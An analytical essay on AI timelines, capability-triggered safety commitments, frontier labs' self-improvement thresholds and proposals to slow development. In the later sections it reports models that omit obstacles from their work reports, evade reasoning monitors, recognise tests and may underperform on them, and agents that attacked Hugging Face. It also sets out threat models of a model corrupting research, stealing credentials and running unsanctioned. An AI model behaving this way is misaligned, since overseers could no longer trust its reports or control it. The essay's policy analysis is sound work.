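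The sceptics' prior is also debatable. It treats all decades alike, but superintelligence is surely more likely to arrive in a decade of rapid progress and enormous investment. And a sceptic who thinks language models are irrelevant to superintelligence should allow for being wrong. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that she is wrong, and a 10% chance of superintelligence within five years if she is, then her overall estimate should be at least 1%. Lovelace would also not have been mistaken to give rapid progress a 1% chance in 1843, since events with a 1% chance usually don't happen.

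So 1% is a defensible minimum for the probability of early arrival, and it justifies some urgent work but not giving up everything else, because the other 99% matters too. Suppose each doubling of the work on a problem adds the same amount to the chance of solving it, as Cotton-Barratt assumes. Suppose also that early and late arrival need entirely different work and are equally hard to prepare for. Then the share of work spent on early arrival should equal its probability, so at 1%, one person in every 100 should prepare for it.

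That share applies to all the work people will ever do on the problem, including work by people who haven't started yet. If 100 people work on it today and 900 more will join before a late arrival, 1% of the total is ten people. All ten have to come from today's 100, because the others will join too late to help with an early arrival. At a 10% chance, the calculation would assign all 100 to early arrival. That is too many, because some of them have to recruit and train the other 900.

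## Which preparations can be tied to capability instead of a date?

Someone who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2045 can still agree on what a company should do when it builds one. They can write this down as a conditional commitment, which names an ability, a test for it, and a safeguard that the company must have in place once a model passes the test. The company has to act early only if AI comes early, so it loses very little by promising if AI comes late.

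OpenAI ties safety commitments to capability in its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two thresholds. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying one. A model with Critical capability could open new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

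At least one model has already crossed OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI rates a model Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached this level. In September it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical and released it with limits on its use for hacking, so even this higher threshold set conditions on release rather than preventing it.

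### How early must the trigger come?

A company needs time to test a model and time to build a safeguard, so the trigger has to come well before the ability becomes dangerous:

trigger level = dangerous level − g × (b + d) − e

Here g is how fast models improve, b is the time needed to build the safeguard, d is the delay before a test detects the ability, and e is a margin for error in the test.

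Suppose models gain 15 points a year on a capabilities index, a safeguard takes six months to build, tests can be three months late, and the margin for error is three points. The trigger for starting work on the safeguard should then be about 14 points below the dangerous level. If AI doubles the pace of progress to 30 points a year, the trigger should be about 26 points below. A company that kept the old trigger could finish its safeguard four and a half months too late.

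Conditional commitments therefore still require an estimate of how fast AI will improve over the next several months, but they don't require agreement on the year in which it becomes dangerous. The short-term forecast is usually easier, though it becomes harder if AI starts to speed up its own development.

The calculation also shows which preparations can wait for a trigger. A company can restrict access to a model, increase monitoring or stop a training run within days or weeks. Security good enough to keep out a foreign intelligence agency may take years to build. If it takes three years, the trigger in this example should be about 52 points below the dangerous level even at the old pace, so in practice the work should start now.

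Laws also take years, but legislators can pass one now that imposes duties only on developers whose models reach a stated level of capability. According to the news site Arab48, OpenAI asked in September 2026 for mandatory national requirements based on capability, and for clear criteria for when developers should slow down or stop.

Tying preparations to capability doesn't work for some dangers. OpenAI tracks a risk in its framework only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and if the harm would be either immediate or impossible to undo. A gradual loss of human influence would be hard to include because it depends on how millions of people and companies use AI, so no test of a single model could detect it.

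### Three companies' thresholds for AI research

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. The table shows OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds from 2025. For Anthropic, it uses Cotra's summary of the policy in force since July 2026.

| Threshold | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer working as an assistant would have helped in 2024 |
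| OpenAI, Critical | AI does research better than the best human scientists, or a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |
| Anthropic | Overall progress is, or is likely to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason |
| Google DeepMind, lower level | The use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past |
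| Google DeepMind, upper level | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |

Some of these thresholds are based on what a model can do, and others on how fast the company is progressing. A company can test a model's abilities before letting researchers use it. Measuring progress takes longer, but it captures every kind of help AI gives, including kinds nobody thought to test.

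The delay matters most for OpenAI's threshold, a fivefold speed-up. If the company waited three months to confirm the speed-up, its models would advance as much as they would have in 15 months at the 2024 pace. At Anthropic's twofold threshold, the same wait would allow only six months' worth of progress, and Anthropic can also act sooner, based on what it expects.

OpenAI's two levels, High and Critical, are far apart. A company where AI had doubled the pace of progress, as METR thinks it roughly has at Anthropic, would probably be above High but well below Critical. OpenAI might therefore pass through much of the dangerous period without crossing another threshold.

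### OpenAI's rating of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. It rated Astra High for self-improvement and Sol below High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). None of the GPT-5.6 models OpenAI assessed in the summer reached High.

thezvi quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the five tests:

- **Internal Research Debugging** gives the model code and logs from OpenAI experiments that failed, and asks it to find the cause.
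- **KernelGen 1P** asks for a small program that does a calculation faster than an existing one on an OpenAI chip, with the same output.
- **NanoGPT** measures how far the model can cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy.
- **PostTrainBench Lite** asks the model to improve an existing language model at a particular task, with limited time and computing power.
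- **MLE-Bench Revised** asks the model to build a machine-learning system with data from a competition, then ranks its predictions against other solutions.

These tests cover much of an engineer's work, so they suit a threshold OpenAI defined by comparison with one. They would reveal much less about the Critical threshold, because each test sets the problem in advance and none requires the model to choose a research direction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's researchers still rarely delegated high-level planning to their agents.

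A survey of OpenAI's researchers provides a rough check on the rating. In October, OpenAI asked them what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's staff. Taken literally, that answer means six people with agents are worth ten without them, so each person's agents are worth about two-thirds of a colleague. That is fairly close to an engineering assistant for every researcher, and the survey came before GPT-6.2's release. But the answers are guesses, and people who have built their routines around a tool may overestimate how much they would struggle without it.

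The rating also depends heavily on which tests OpenAI uses. Astra and Sol score almost the same on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but only Astra is rated High. thezvi thinks the five tests don't give a very good picture on their own, but are good enough when combined with what OpenAI's staff have learned from using the models.

OpenAI described two main ways a model like Astra could cause harm from inside the company. The model could corrupt research that people later rely on, for example by altering test results, adding security flaws to research software or giving misleading accounts of experiments. Such changes might look like ordinary work and do no harm until OpenAI used them in a later model. Astra might also obtain passwords or copies of models and run without permission.

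In response, OpenAI expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour, strengthened the isolation of models during training and testing, and restricted the versions of Astra that refuse fewer cybersecurity requests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the next day, describes these measures as layers, so that one may catch what another misses. The company had already held back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's own advisory group reviews its safeguards.

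thezvi praised OpenAI for admitting that Astra had reached High, but doubted that the safeguards would be enough if they were ever badly needed. There are specific reasons for doubt. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as thezvi quotes it, both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. In some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at getting round software that monitors its written reasoning. Misleading reports are part of the first danger OpenAI described, and monitoring is one of its main defences.

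### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

In early November 2026, Anthropic said in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress. On 6 November, Cotra wrote that the company seemed to have crossed it already. She relied on METR's new estimate that progress was about 1.9 times as fast as before, mainly because of AI.

METR's figures are close enough to the threshold of 2 to make Cotra's reading plausible, but they don't settle the question. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's policy also uses the fastest sustained past rate as its baseline, whereas METR compared the past year with the period just before it. If Anthropic had once sustained a pace 20% faster than in that earlier period, the speed-up under its policy would be about 1.6.

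However, Anthropic meets the policy's threshold if it merely expects progress to double, and AI only has to be a plausible cause. The company relied on such an expectation when it told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, as Zinner reported. Acting on a forecast gives Anthropic more time to prepare, but outsiders can't check a forecast about models they have never seen.

Anthropic has since delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. If progress is twice as fast as it used to be, a six-week delay gives up about as much progress as a three-month delay used to.

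### Late tests

Thresholds that apply at release can come too late for self-improvement, because a company can use a model for its own research months before selling it. OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first model it has released externally that meets the High threshold, which leaves open whether an unreleased model met it earlier.

Companies' internal safeguards have often been weaker too. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning said companies had repeatedly left safeguards off models they used internally. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal tests that lacked some of OpenAI's usual safeguards.

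A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of doing so than GPT-6 Astra. Based on uneven results, thezvi suspects that this made it do worse than it could have on some biology tests.

Models that hide an ability during testing can make a pass much less reliable. Suppose 30% of models at some stage have a dangerous ability, and a test detects it 80% of the time without false alarms. A model that passes then has an 8% chance of being dangerous. If models that recognise the test hide the ability more often, so that the test detects only 40% of dangerous models, the chance rises to 20%. OpenAI can partly allow for this by acting when it can't rule out an ability, as it did with Astra's hacking skills. But if it applied that rule strictly to models that can fool every test, it would have to treat all of them as dangerous.

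### Companies as their own judges

A company usually decides for itself whether its model has crossed a threshold, even though it loses money and time if it decides that the model has. METR examined how Anthropic made this decision in its February 2026 risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research.

Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found that the sample was too small, the answers were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic's argument also left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on this evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a whole field.

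Anthropic was probably right about Opus 4.6, but a method that gives the right answer for a model far below the threshold may fail for one close to it. Anthropic can meet its current threshold long before full automation, and this threshold covers the possibility that METR said Anthropic had overlooked.

Companies can also change their commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The threshold Anthropic met in November was in a version of its policy that had been in force for only about four months. OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework in 2025 and said it would handle that risk in other ways.

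Some changes to companies' voluntary policies are sensible, because companies learn more about the risks and old tests become too easy. But a company has the most reason to rewrite a promise when it is hardest to keep, so the promise has the least force then. A law could prevent this by requiring an outside body to approve changes. *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (Kumari, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that these policies may eventually have to become mandatory standards, with auditors, governments or international bodies involved.

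### Ways to slow down near the threshold

If a company crosses a threshold before its safeguards are ready, the obvious response is to slow down until they are. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI has said it does not know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely, though it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Pachocki wants companies to develop AI as fast as their confidence in its safety allows and to coordinate a slowdown when necessary, but this leaves open who decides how much confidence is enough.

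Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the companies would coordinate how fast they advance, and governments would cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

Evaluators could make the second step possible, though they wouldn't slow anything down by themselves. A company might be willing to pause if its competitors did too, but it would need to know that they weren't secretly training a better model. Evaluators inside each company could confirm this without publishing trade secrets. The companies might also need government permission, since competition law often restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce.

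The AI company employees who signed a statement on the speed of AI development want international tools for managing that speed. Creating these tools would cost little compared with using them. Governments could wait for agreed warning signs before using them, but would have to create them in advance, because negotiating an agreement can take years, which is too long if a crisis lasts months.

Lifland and colleagues want much faster action, starting with an industry-wide pause, or at least a substantial slowdown, followed by an international agreement. They argue that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave people in an extremely bad position. In July, the AI Futures Project had published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario of how AI development should go. In *AI #176 Part 2*, thezvi recommended taking it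 seriously without endorsing everything in it.

In November 2026, EconoTimes reported that nonprofits in California were suing five groups of AI developers to stop them from building or deploying more capable systems. The nonprofits also want to bar AI from conducting or directing research into such systems on its own. A court order would be easier to enforce than a promise, but it would not bind developers who weren't part of the case.

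| Proposal | How it would slow AI | Main cost | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's three steps | Outside evaluators, then coordination between companies and governments | Less secrecy at first, slower progress later | Companies, then governments |
| Employees' statement | International tools for managing the speed of development | Negotiation now, slower progress if governments use the tools | Governments |
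| Lifland and colleagues | An industry-wide pause, then an international agreement | The benefits of better AI, for as long as it lasts | Companies, then governments |
| California lawsuit | A ban on more capable systems and on research directed by AI | The same, but only for the companies sued | A court |

### The case against slowing down

The most common objection to a pause is that China would catch up. If the leading American company is nine months ahead of its Chinese rivals, a six-week pause would use up about a sixth of that lead, and a one-year pause would use up all of it. The United States could therefore stay ahead after a short pause near the threshold, but it would need an agreement with China to stay ahead after a long one.

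This objection assumes that the lead is secure. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the instructions for training it and perhaps the model itself. Building it first would then give the company only a brief advantage, and Chinese developers might run the same AI with fewer safeguards. A company with poor security therefore gains less by racing than its lead suggests, though pausing wouldn't solve the problem unless the company used the time to improve its security.

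If advanced AI would cure diseases, delaying it would also mean more deaths. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of everyone alive. If AI would prevent a tenth of these deaths, about six million more people would die during a one-year delay. This equals the expected number of deaths from a 0.075% chance of human extinction. For someone who counts only people now alive, and counts each death equally, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. Anyone who also cares about future generations would accept a delay for a smaller reduction.

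Nick Bostrom gives more weight to what people alive today could gain. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since everyone now alive will eventually die without some great advance in medicine. He finds that people could rationally accept quite a high risk of catastrophe for much longer and better lives. But under many of his assumptions, the best course is to develop very capable AI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

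A conditional commitment suits Bostrom's strategy because its threshold marks when to pause. But people would have to trust companies to stop when they were closest to success, and the companies have already rewritten some of their commitments.

In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher argues that slowing down is not enough, because models increasingly know when people are watching them. Future experiments would therefore reveal almost nothing new about how the models would behave without human control, however long developers spent on them. If that is right, extra months of ordinary testing would add little safety. Developers would have to spend a pause on work that doesn't rely on the model's good behaviour in tests, such as isolating the model better or learning to detect its goals from its internal workings.
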